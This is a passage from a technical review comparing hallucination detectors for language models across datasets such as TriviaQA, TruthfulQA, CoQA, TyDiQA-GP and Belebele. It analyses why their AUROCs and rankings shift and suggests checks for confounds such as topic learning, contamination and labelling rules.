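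Sampling temperature also affects how often a model repeats an error. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the misconception with probability 0.7. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise that probability to 0.84, and ten samples would then all repeat the misconception 19% of the time. Two studies that use the same model and questions but different temperatures could therefore find different shares of repeated errors.

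### The fall from TriviaQA to TruthfulQA

The table shows AUROCs on both datasets for two of the models that Li and colleagues tested. SAPLMA and MIND are the two trained probes.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, inference version | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
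| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| EigenScore | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Stated confidence | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MIND | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Every detector in the table does worse on TruthfulQA. With Llama-3.1-8B, length-normalised entropy falls to chance, and SelfCheckGPT drops by 0.25. SAPLMA drops by 0.15 and semantic entropy by about the same amount, but SAPLMA starts much higher, so it loses about a third of its lead over chance (0.5), while semantic entropy loses three quarters.

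The comparison between SAPLMA and SelfCheckGPT fits the idea of repeated errors best. On four of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, the two are within 0.04 of each other on TriviaQA, while SAPLMA leads by 0.08 to 0.19 on TruthfulQA. The comparison between SAPLMA and semantic entropy fits less clearly, because SAPLMA's lead is almost the same on both datasets for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen3-14B.

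With Llama-3.1-8B, P(True) and perplexity fall the most, by 0.33 and 0.29, although neither compares samples. This still fits the explanation, because a model that has learned a misconception may assign a high probability both to the false answer and to that answer being true. It is harder to explain why stated confidence falls less than P(True), since both come from asking the same model about the same answer.

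The TruthfulQA test set is small, so its AUROCs are imprecise. On Llama-3.2-3B, SAPLMA's 95% interval (0.68 to 0.82) is clearly above that of length-normalised entropy (0.42 to 0.60) but overlaps with SelfCheckGPT's (0.57 to 0.76). AUROCs below 0.5 also appear to have been subtracted from 1, so an AUROC of 0.55 for semantic entropy in the published table could originally have been 0.45, which would mean that wrong answers varied less than right ones.

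Song and colleagues provide a second test. With Qwen2.5-7B, SelfCheckGPT falls from 0.75 on TriviaQA to 0.55 on TruthfulQA, and semantic entropy falls from 0.76 to 0.65, while SAPLMA falls only from 0.62 to 0.60. The sampling-based detectors also lose more with Llama-2-7b. But semantic entropy still beats SAPLMA on TruthfulQA with both models, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. Repeated errors may explain why sampling-based detectors get worse on TruthfulQA, but a probe won't necessarily do better there.

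### An AUROC of 0.27

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested their activation-variance detector on TruthfulQA and obtained an AUROC of 0.27, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The detector feeds the variances from ten completions to a small trained classifier. They argue that the score is low because TruthfulQA's false answers are confident myths, which a model produces with little variation.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the classifier's score, because the classifier learned from labelled TruthfulQA answers. If low variance went with false answers, it should have learned that rule and scored above 0.5.

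The way the test pairs its answers could explain the result, even if myths played no part. The dataset supplies one true and one false answer to each question. If the ten completions depend only on the question, both answers have the same variances. A random split often puts one answer in the training set and its partner in the test set. A classifier that has memorised the first answer's label will then give the second the same label, which is always wrong. The paper's appendix also lists a temperature of 0 for all generated text. At that setting, the ten completions would normally be identical and have no variance, so it is unclear what the detector measured.

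Their results for SelfCheckGPT don't show a weakness specific to misconceptions either. Across 12 models, it averages 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.56 on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions not designed around false beliefs.

### Errors made with high certainty

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked directly for confident errors by combining methods for detecting whether a model has the correct knowledge with measures of its certainty. Models sometimes gave wrong answers with high certainty even when they had the correct knowledge, and these errors appeared consistently across models and datasets. Confident errors are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to TruthfulQA.

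*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts a model's false answers by the model's estimated confidence in them. It calls those above a threshold delusions and the rest ordinary hallucinations, so the share of errors that count as delusions depends on where researchers set the threshold. Delusions tend to persist even when the model receives evidence against them.

A model might repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because it never learned the correction. Or it might have learned the correction and give it when someone phrases the question differently. If all ten samples repeat the myth, semantic entropy is 0 in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

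A probe might do better when the model has learned the correction as well as the myth, because the model's activations could then contain some trace of the truth. When the model has learned only the myth, there may be no such trace. To test this, researchers would need to sort TruthfulQA errors by whether the model can produce the right answer under other prompts, and calculate a probe's AUROC for each group. Li and colleagues and Song and colleagues report AUROC only for all errors together. Lin and colleagues warn that it is hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer, so the sorting would be uncertain.

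#### Reasoning can make the same error more confident

The prompt can also affect how certain a model is of a wrong answer. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, compared models' direct answers with those given after step-by-step reasoning. In one example, a model answers that the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer", although it is actually closest in early January. A detector gives this answer a high risk score when the model answers directly, but only an average score when the model gives the same answer after several steps of reasoning.

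A trivia question shows the same effect. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model that reasoned step by step named the wrong one and cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated confidence could rise from 0.2 to 1.0. Sampling repeatedly still gave some sign of the error, because the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one run and 1 of 20 in another.

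Cheng and colleagues first measured the effect on multiple-choice questions. On a set of science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 67% to 88% and cut the entropy of its answer probabilities by 93%. The AUROC of those probabilities fell from 0.78 to 0.70, meaning the remaining mistakes were harder to detect.

The main experiment covered eight detectors, four models, four datasets, three styles of reasoning prompt and two labelling rules. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. Many combinations share the same questions and models, so this is weaker evidence than 768 independent tests would be.

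Cheng and colleagues conclude that sampling-based detectors are more robust to reasoning. Across all four datasets, EigenScore fell in 48 of 96 combinations and perplexity in 64. But the advantage of sampling doesn't hold for every detector and dataset. On TriviaQA, the inference version of SelfCheckGPT fell in 21 of 24 combinations, while perplexity fell in 13. On TruthfulQA, which they analysed separately, the effect of reasoning varied from model to model.

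### Other explanations for the fall

Mistakes in TruthfulQA's reference answers are too rare to explain the fall. Lin and colleagues asked an outside reviewer to choose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, and the reviewer disagreed with them on 7%. If 7% of labels were wrong at random, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.92 would drop to 0.86, but SelfCheckGPT's dropped to 0.67. Three other explanations are more plausible.

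#### Right answers may vary more

A TriviaQA question usually has one right answer, whereas many TruthfulQA questions have several. The question about smashing a mirror has true answers that differ in meaning, such as "The mirror will break," "Nothing in particular will happen," and "You may cut yourself." If ten samples split four, three and three among these answers, the semantic entropy is 1.09, more than three times that of the known trivia answer. Higher entropy on right answers could therefore lower AUROC, even if the model never repeats an error.

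Evasive answers add to this problem. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as true because it asserts nothing false. The best version of GPT-3 in their tests gave true answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time. Nearly two thirds of its true answers were therefore uninformative.

Li and colleagues' rules for excluding evasive answers may have let some stay in the test as right answers. The researchers use a language model to label answers and instruct it to treat an explicit statement of not knowing as an abstention. But in an example they give the model, "I have no comment" is in the list of acceptable answers.

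Researchers could test this explanation with scores they already have, by mixing the two datasets. For one model and one sampling-based detector, they would calculate two new AUROCs:

- **Wrong answers from TruthfulQA against right answers from TriviaQA.** A low AUROC would show that the errors on TruthfulQA vary unusually little, as repeated misconceptions would.
- **Wrong answers from TriviaQA against right answers from TruthfulQA.** A low AUROC would show that the right answers on TruthfulQA vary unusually much.

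Both could be low, in which case the two causes are working together.

#### Probes may learn the topic

SAPLMA's results on TruthfulQA may come from recognising a question's topic rather than recognising false answers. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of law and health questions, and the model gets 80% of the law questions and 20% of the health questions wrong. A probe that has learned only to tell the topics apart could give every law answer the same high score and every health answer the same low score. Its AUROC would be 0.80, which is higher than SAPLMA's 0.77 with Llama-3.1-8B.

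The results of detectors that read activations but make little or no use of labels also suggest that training on the dataset matters. With Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore and CCS both score 0.53 on TruthfulQA, so access to activations alone is not enough. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for testing models without any examples from the dataset, whereas Li and colleagues train their probes on part of it.

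As a simple check, researchers could calculate SAPLMA's AUROC within each of the 38 categories and average the results. A probe that has learned only the category would score 0.5. Some categories contain very few questions, so researchers would have to combine results from several models or merge similar categories. They could also train a classifier on the text of the questions alone. If this classifier did as well as SAPLMA, SAPLMA's score would be no evidence that the model's activations reveal whether an answer is false.

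#### Newer models may have seen the questions or lost the misconceptions

Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the TruthfulQA questions because GPT-3 got them wrong at least some of the time. Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 came out years later and may no longer repeat the same misconceptions. If so, their errors on these questions could be ordinary guesses, and the fall in AUROC would need another explanation.

Researchers could count how many wrong answers match the false reference answers, which list the misconceptions. If few matched, repeated misconceptions could not account for much of the fall. Li and colleagues gave the false reference answers to their labelling model and had it write a short reason for each label, so their stored results may already contain most of the information needed for this count.

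TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, along with its true and false reference answers, so newer models may have trained on it. A model that memorised the true answers would repeat them consistently, which would help sampling-based detectors recognise them as correct. A model that memorised the false answers might repeat those too, which would make its errors harder to detect.

If a model can complete a TruthfulQA question word for word from its first half, that is a sign of contamination. A stronger test would use new questions about misconceptions, written after the model's training cutoff and matched to TruthfulQA's in topic and difficulty. If the detectors ranked the same way on both sets, contamination would be an unlikely cause of the ranking on TruthfulQA.

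## Questions about a supplied passage

Detectors rank differently on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, even though both require a model to answer from memory. Their rankings on CoQA, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, resemble those on TriviaQA, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.92. This similarity is surprising because a passage changes both what counts as an error and what a detector can pick up.

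### How researchers built CoQA

*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) contains 127,000 questions about 8,399 passages, which average 271 words and include children's stories, news and school English exams. Two paid workers read the same passage. One asked questions and the other answered them for about 15 turns.

In one passage, Jessica is turning 80 and expects three relatives to visit. The questions about it are "Who had a birthday?", "How old would she be?", "Did she plan to have any visitors?", "How many?" and "Who?" The last two make no sense without the earlier questions. In a sample of 150 questions, about half referred back to earlier parts of the conversation with a word such as "he" or "it", and another 20% did so without such a word, as "How many?" does.

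The answerer first highlighted the supporting text, which the software copied into the answer box for editing. The answers are therefore free text but stay close to the passage. They average 2.7 words, and about 20% are simply "yes" or "no". Yatskar (2018) calculated in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* that a program that only copied phrases or answered yes or no could score 97.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers.

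Reddy and colleagues collected three extra reference answers for each development and test question. The new answerers had to guess the original answer and saw it after each turn. This kept the conversation coherent, but it probably made the extra answers more alike than independent answers would have been.

Kuhn et al. and Du et al. both use the development set, whose roughly 8,000 questions come from only 500 passages. A random split will often put questions about the same passage in both the training and the test set. Test answers about the same passage also aren't independent of each other, so standard errors that assume independence are probably too small.

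The two groups may also have handled the conversations differently. Kuhn and colleagues put the earlier questions and their reference answers in the prompt, so a model's early mistake couldn't affect its later answers, as it could in real use. The template printed by Du and colleagues includes only a passage and one question. Unless they added the earlier turns to the passage, about 70% of the questions would refer to something missing from the prompt.

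Du and colleagues also wrongly call TruthfulQA an "open-book conversational" dataset. Its questions are unrelated to each other, and the paper's own appendix lists it among the datasets without context.

### Truth and support

When the prompt includes a passage, many errors are misreadings of it. In another CoQA passage, written just before the 2013 election for governor of Virginia, the Democrat Terry McAuliffe leads the Republican Ken Cuccinelli in the polls. The questioner asks who McAuliffe's opponent is and then "What party does he belong to?" A model that takes "he" to mean McAuliffe will give the wrong party, even if it knows both men's parties.

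An answer can also be true but unsupported. If someone asked who won the election, "McAuliffe" would be true, but the passage contains only polls. A service that answers questions about a customer's documents should flag that answer, whereas a quiz grader should accept it. If a passage is out of date, an answer can also be supported but false.

The distinction rarely matters in CoQA, where 98.7% of questions have an answer in the passage and answerers highlighted the evidence for it. An answer that matches the reference is therefore normally supported by the passage too. The distinction matters more for longer answers, which can include extra details. Li and colleagues write that their labels count "unsupported content" as hallucination, but their instructions to the labelling model mention only "fabricated facts". A true detail that is missing from the passage is unsupported but not fabricated,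 so the labelling model could mark it either way.

### What a passage changes for each kind of detector

Likelihood-based detectors have trouble with supplied passages because a model can easily copy a wrong answer from them. For example, once a model has written "Ken", the passage makes "Cuccinelli" almost certain, even if the question was about another candidate. Most of the model's uncertainty is in the first token, and perplexity averages that token with the high-probability tokens after it.

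Sampling-based detectors miss misreadings that the model repeats across samples, just as they miss repeated misconceptions. Yes-or-no questions cause a further problem because their answers can have only two meanings. If ten samples split evenly between "yes" and "no", the model is guessing, but the semantic entropy is only 0.69. If seven samples agree on the right answer to an open question and the other three all differ, the entropy is 0.94, so the detector would rate the right answer as riskier than the guess.

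Self-assessment can be less reliable when a passage is supplied, even though the model can check its answer against the text. Du and colleagues include the passage in their P(True) prompt, but the AUROC on Llama-2-7b falls from 0.56 on TriviaQA to 0.46 on CoQA. With Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues found a fall from 0.88 to 0.77. A model that has misread a sentence may misread it again when it checks its answer.

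A probe can detect whether an answer fits the passage only if the model's input includes the passage when researchers record the activations. Du and colleagues write that they put the question before the answer, but they don't mention the passage. With only "How many?" and "Three" as input, the activations would contain nothing about Jessica's visitors. HaloScope still scored 0.76 on CoQA, so either the input did include the passage or the detector relied on something else, such as the type of question.

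### Why CoQA and TriviaQA rank detectors alike

Answers in both datasets are mostly short, and each question usually has only one right answer. A model that can't determine which person "he" refers to may alternate between two names, much as it does between film titles in a quiz. When the question is about Jessica in a children's story, there is also no popular misconception for the model to repeat. Noise also affects the rankings less, because both test sets in the study by Du and colleagues are roughly ten times as large as TruthfulQA's.

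Detectors can rank similarly on two datasets but have different AUROCs. With Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of the 17 rows in Li and colleagues' results show a lower AUROC on CoQA than on TriviaQA, and the median fall is 0.11. The exception is HaloScope, whose results for this model are unreliable. Less accurate labels on CoQA could explain part of the fall. Kuhn and colleagues found that their automatic labels agreed with human judgement less often on CoQA, and random labelling errors move every AUROC towards 0.5 without necessarily changing the order.

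Much of the agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak detectors. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same eight detectors lead on both TriviaQA and CoQA, but the rank correlation among those eight is only 0.43, compared with 0.92 for all 17 rows. The inference version of SelfCheckGPT falls from first place on TriviaQA to seventh on CoQA. CoQA results can therefore help rule out weak detectors but are less useful for choosing among the strong ones.

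### Does semantic entropy break the pattern?

In the Llama-2-7b results of Du and colleagues, semantic entropy's score falls from 0.73 on TriviaQA to 0.63 on CoQA, while the other sampling-based detectors change by about 0.02 or less. Li and colleagues found a similar fall with Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.71 to 0.59. Because most detectors do worse on CoQA, the next table compares semantic entropy's fall with the average fall of lexical similarity and EigenScore, which also compare sampled answers but don't group them by meaning.

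| Source | Tested model | Fall in semantic entropy's AUROC | Average fall of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Llama-2-7b | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Du and colleagues | OPT-6.7b | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 0.16 | 0.18 |

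Only Llama-2-7b shows a large extra fall. The two Llama-3 models show a small one, the Qwen3 models show none, and on OPT-6.7b semantic entropy falls less than the other two detectors. Any explanation therefore has to account for why only some models show the problem.

### Grouping answers without their question

One possible cause is that the inference model groups some answers without their question in its input. "Yes" and "She did" are equivalent answers to "Did she plan to have any visitors?", but neither implies the other without the question.

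Suppose ten samples consist of six "Yes", three "She did" and one "No", and "Yes" is right. If the inference model is given the question with the answers, it should group "Yes" with "She did", forming clusters of nine and one with an entropy of 0.33. If it is given only the answers and separates "Yes" from "She did", the clusters contain six, three and one, and the entropy rises to 0.90. A wrong answer to another question, whose samples split six to four between two names, has an entropy of 0.67. Leaving out the question would therefore make the right answer look more like a hallucination than the wrong one.

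Kuhn and colleagues, who include the question in the inference model's input, checked 300 of the model's decisions on each dataset by hand and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.3% on CoQA. The check showed no particular weakness on CoQA, although many of the decisions there were easy because most CoQA samples agree with one another. In their experiments, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.06 lower on CoQA than on TriviaQA, and length-normalised entropy's was 0.05 lower. Grouping was much less accurate on CoQA at a temperature of 1.5, where only 61% of the decisions were correct and many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage.

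Li and colleagues probably leave the question out when they compute semantic entropy. Their description of the method mentions only the sampled answers, whereas they say they join the prompt to each answer before comparing answers for another detector, SAR. Du and colleagues don't specify the input to their inference model.

Even with the question, an inference model may not have enough information to tell whether two answers agree. Reddy and colleagues give "Ken Cuccinelli" and "A Republican candidate" as two valid answers to "Who is his opponent?" The model would need the passage, or knowledge of Virginia politics, to recognise that both answers refer to the same man.

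This explanation can still hold even though the results of the inference version of SelfCheckGPT hardly change between the two datasets on Llama-2-7b, because that method counts only contradictions. If the inference model treats "Yes" and "She did" as unrelated, semantic entropy puts them in separate clusters, but SelfCheckGPT does not raise its risk score.

This explanation could also fit the difference between Llama-2-7b and OPT-6.7b. Ten identical answers of "Yes" are easy to group without the question, so the problem arises mainly when a model mixes fragments with full sentences. Llama-2-7b was the chat version and may have mixed them more often than OPT-6.7b, but Du and colleagues don't report the form of the answers.

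Sample weighting is an alternative explanation, at least for the results of Li and colleagues. They weight each sampled answer by the probability of its whole text, which favours short answers. Suppose three samples say "Ken Cuccinelli", each with probability 0.4, and two full sentences name McAuliffe, each with probability 0.01. The Cuccinelli cluster gets 98% of the weight, and the entropy is 0.08, whereas counting samples would give 0.67. The weighting would hide a real disagreement even if the inference model grouped every answer correctly.

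Researchers could separate the two causes without generating new answers. They would group the stored samples three times, first using only the answers, then adding the question, and then adding the passage. For each grouping, they would calculate the entropy with and without the weights. If missing context causes the extra fall, adding the question should raise the AUROC more on CoQA than on TriviaQA.

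### SQuAD and RAGTruth

Li and colleagues also tested two other datasets that supply text. SQuAD 2.0 asks separate questions about Wikipedia passages, and many of the questions can't be answered from the passage. RAGTruth tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes a longer answer from retrieved text. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD 2.0 | RAGTruth |
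|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, inference version | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| SAPLMA | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| PRISM | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The probes SAPLMA and PRISM do much better on SQuAD 2.0 than on CoQA, and unanswerable questions may be the reason. In 50 passages from the SQuAD 2.0 development set, Yatskar counted 230 questions marked as unanswerable, half of the total, compared with five in 50 CoQA passages. One of the SQuAD questions asks when a correlation is positive, although the passage describes it as strictly negative. Li and colleagues drop abstentions, so most of the remaining answers to these questions are invented, and a probe can score well by recognising the kind of question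 without judging the answer. Yatskar also found that 11% of the 230 questions did have an answer.

On RAGTruth, semantic entropy falls to chance with Llama-3.1-8B. Fragments are an unlikely cause, because the answers are longer. Two long answers rarely contain exactly the same information, so the inference model may put each of the five samples in its own cluster. Without weights, every question would then have an entropy of 1.61, and the detector couldn't rank the answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, however, semantic entropy scores 0.60, compared with 0.54 for length-normalised entropy.

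Detectors don't always rank similarly across datasets that supply a passage. With Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking on CoQA correlates at 0.88 with the ranking on SQuAD 2.0 and at 0.91 with the ranking on RAGTruth. With Qwen3-8B, these correlations are 0.70 and 0.41. P(True) with Qwen3-8B ranks first on CoQA (AUROC 0.75) but thirteenth of 17 on RAGTruth (0.57). Longer answers may be harder to judge as a whole, or the model may be approving details that are true but missing from the retrieved text. Researchers could test the second possibility by asking the model whether the text supports the answer, instead of whether the answer is true, and comparing the two AUROCs.

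## Multilingual question answering

CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and RAGTruth are in English. TyDiQA-GP is part of a multilingual dataset, but researchers who test hallucination detectors usually use only its English questions. Evidence about how detectors perform in other languages has to come from other tests.

### TyDiQA and its English questions

Jonathan Clark and colleagues published TyDiQA in 2020 to test question answering in 11 languages with very different structures, including Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Korean and English. Native speakers wrote the questions in each language, so none are translations. Each writer saw only the opening of a Wikipedia article and asked a question it did not answer. CoQA's questioners could see the whole passage and borrow its wording.

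In TyDiQA's main task, a system has to search a whole article. The gold-passage task, the "GP" in TyDiQA-GP, is easier because it supplies one passage that contains the answer.

*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used only the English questions in TyDiQA-GP, as Du and colleagues had. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) reports 3,696 questions, the same number as Du and colleagues, so it almost certainly used the same set. HaloScope's AUROC of 0.94 on TyDiQA-GP is therefore no evidence that it would work in Bengali or Finnish.

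### Why the order changes within English

Even within English, detector rankings on TyDiQA-GP differ greatly between models. The table's first two columns of AUROCs come from Du and colleagues, and the last two come from Hu and colleagues.

| Detector | Llama-2-7b | OPT-6.7b | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
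| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| EigenScore | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.49 | 0.75 | – | – |
| HaloScope | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

On Llama-2-7b, the three detectors that use token probabilities score between 0.74 and 0.78. Lexical similarity, EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT, which use sampled answers but not token probabilities, all score below 0.5. Sampling itself can't be the cause of the low scores, because two of the three higher-scoring detectors also use sampled answers. On OPT-6.7b this division disappears, and SelfCheckGPT leads the baselines at 0.75.

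The difference persists in larger models of the same two families. On Llama-2-13b, semantic entropy scores 0.73 and SelfCheckGPT scores 0.52, while on OPT-13b semantic entropy scores 0.56 and SelfCheckGPT scores 0.76. Perplexity (0.79) also remained far ahead of lexical similarity (0.46) on Llama-2-7b with a different random sample of test questions.

#### Long passages

Hu and colleagues attribute the poor results of perplexity and HaloScope on TyDiQA-GP to its long contexts, and contrast it with TriviaQA, where answers are often one or two tokens long. But with Llama-2-7b, both detectors did better on TyDiQA-GP than on TriviaQA. The questions and passages come from the same English dataset, so passage length alone can't explain opposite results.

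The passages may not be especially long. The example Du and colleagues print, about the Zhou dynasty, has 100 words, while CoQA's passages average 271. Lexical similarity ranked first among the nine baselines on CoQA with Llama-2-7b, so long passages don't necessarily hurt its performance.

#### Answer format and labels

The form of the answers is a more promising explanation. As on CoQA, Llama-2-7b and OPT-6.7b may have phrased their answers differently, since only Llama-2-7b was a chat model. Asked for the longest dynasty in China's history, one model might write "Zhou dynasty" and another "The longest dynasty in China's history was the Zhou dynasty."

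Hu and colleagues count an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.7 or its score on BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity, exceeds 0.5. If the reference answer is "Zhou dynasty", a correct ten-word sentence containing that phrase has a ROUGE-L score of only 0.33, because its other eight words are missing from the reference. The rule would mark this sentence wrong unless its BLEURT score exceeded 0.5.

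Such a sentence could also have low perplexity, because it repeats words from the question that the model can easily predict. Perplexity would then assign a low risk score to an answer labelled as a hallucination. If this happened often, it could explain the AUROC of 0.31 on Qwen-2.5-7B, which is too far below 0.5 to look like random scoring.

Hu and colleagues' data split could strengthen the effect. They generate ten answers to each question and call the question "known" if at least one matches the reference. They train on three quarters of the known questions and test on the remaining quarter and all the unknown ones. If a model always answers a question correctly but in a form that doesn't count as a match, the question goes into the test set as unknown.

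The Llama-2-7b results are harder to explain this way. The model's long answers would need to have less probable tokens than its short ones, perhaps because the chat model added its own remarks. Comparing the length and perplexity of right and wrong answers from each model would test this.

To check whether their labelling rule mattered, Du and colleagues replaced BLEURT with ROUGE-L. On TyDiQA-GP, the detectors' scores changed little, from 0.78 to 0.75 for perplexity and from 0.44 to 0.46 for lexical similarity. On TruthfulQA, perplexity's score fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and lexical similarity's rose from 0.56 to 0.68. The TyDiQA-GP result therefore doesn't depend on a peculiarity of BLEURT, but both measures could still give full-sentence answers lower marks. Human labels for a few hundred answers would be a better check.

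### Belebele and multiple-choice questions

Belebele, the multilingual dataset in the tests by Li and colleagues, has the same questions and passages in 122 language variants, including English. The researchers don't name the variants they sampled, and they report a single AUROC for each detector and model, so readers can't tell how much of the test was in languages other than English, or which ones.

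Belebele also differs from most of the other datasets in that the model answers with the letter of an option. ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions in English, is a useful comparison because it is also multiple-choice. The table includes a version of SelfCheckGPT that uses BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | Llama-3.1-8B, Belebele | Qwen3-8B, ARC | Qwen3-8B, Belebele |
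|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore version | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference version | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| MIND | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

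With Llama-3.1-8B, P(True) falls to chance on Belebele, and the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT ranks first, up from sixth on ARC-Challenge. Its AUROC is almost the same on both datasets, but the detectors that beat it on ARC-Challenge, mostly probes, do worse on Belebele. With Qwen3-8B, the BERTScore version is close to chance on both datasets, and MIND ranks first on Belebele.

For the two models in the table, P(True) scores much higher on ARC-Challenge than on Belebele. Both datasets are multiple choice, so the format alone doesn't explain the fall. With Llama-3.2-3B, however, P(True) scores only 0.53 on ARC-Challenge and 0.52 on Belebele, so language isn't needed to explain its low score on Belebele.

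The prompts may contribute to the fall. Li and colleagues published the instructions for P(True) and stated confidence only in English. If they used the same instructions for every language, the model had to read a passage in one language and follow grading instructions in another. The BERTScore version avoids this problem because, when answers are letters, it mainly has to detect whether the samples chose the same letter, whatever the language of the passage.

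The inference version replaces each letter with the option's text where it can, then passes that text to an inference model trained on English. This could explain why its score falls by 0.06 with Llama-3.1-8B, but its score rises by 0.05 with Qwen3-8B.

Belebele and ARC-Challenge differ in more than language. ARC-Challenge has no passages, and its questions are all about science. Comparing Belebele's English version with its other versions would better isolate the effect of language, because the questions are the same.

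### The same facts in five languages

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) compare languages more directly in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For the factual questions, they used GPT-4o-mini to translate facts about capitals, countries and official languages from English, with about 2,400 to 2,500 facts of each kind. In a manual check of 600 translations, about 90% were correct. They also used multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities, which were not available in Urdu.

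Asked for the capital of Irion County, which is Mertzon, Llama-70B answers correctly in English and German but outputs "Albemarle" in Hindi and "Harbor Beach" in Bengali. The model has the fact but produces it only in some languages.

Datta and colleagues tested probes, a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares wording, and semantic entropy. They trained a separate probe for each language and kind of question, using activations from the first token of the answer. Their main finding is that accuracy falls much more than AUROC outside English. To compare the two changes, they calculate, for a language $L$,

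$$\mathrm{TPHR}(L) = \log_{10}\frac{|\mathrm{Accuracy}(\mathrm{EN}) - \mathrm{Accuracy}(L)|}{|\mathrm{AUROC}(\mathrm{EN}) - \mathrm{AUROC}(L)|}.$$

A value of 1 means accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC. But the ratio can be very large when the change in AUROC is tiny. For Mistral-24B on capitals, accuracy falls from 80% in English to 29% in Bengali while the probe's AUROC rises by about 0.01, which gives a value of 1.71. With about 500 test answers, the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so a slightly different test set could produce a very different ratio.

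The next table converts the published ratios back into changes in AUROC for Bengali, averaged over the four models. The probe's AUROC fell in every row, but the ratios don't show whether the other two detectors got better or worse.

| Questions | Accuracy, English to Bengali | Change for the probe | Change for SelfCheckGPT | Change for semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% to 28% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
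| Countries | 78% to 28% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Official languages | 81% to 31% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Science, multiple choice | 61% to 42% | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Humanities, multiple choice | 66% to 42% | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The probe's performance changes least on questions about capitals and countries and most on the multiple-choice questions, so moving to another language can favour different detectors depending on the type of question. Datta and colleagues report that the probes still outperformed the sampling-based detectors in every language. However, the probes had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of question, while the other detectors did not need this training.

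The multiple-choice results also weaken the claim that detectors are more robust than the models they check. Guessing gives an accuracy of 25% and an AUROC of 0.5. From English to Bengali, average accuracy on science falls from 61% to 42% and the probe's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.66, so both lose about half of their lead over guessing. On capitals, however, the probe loses only about a sixth of its lead, while accuracy drops by almost two thirds.

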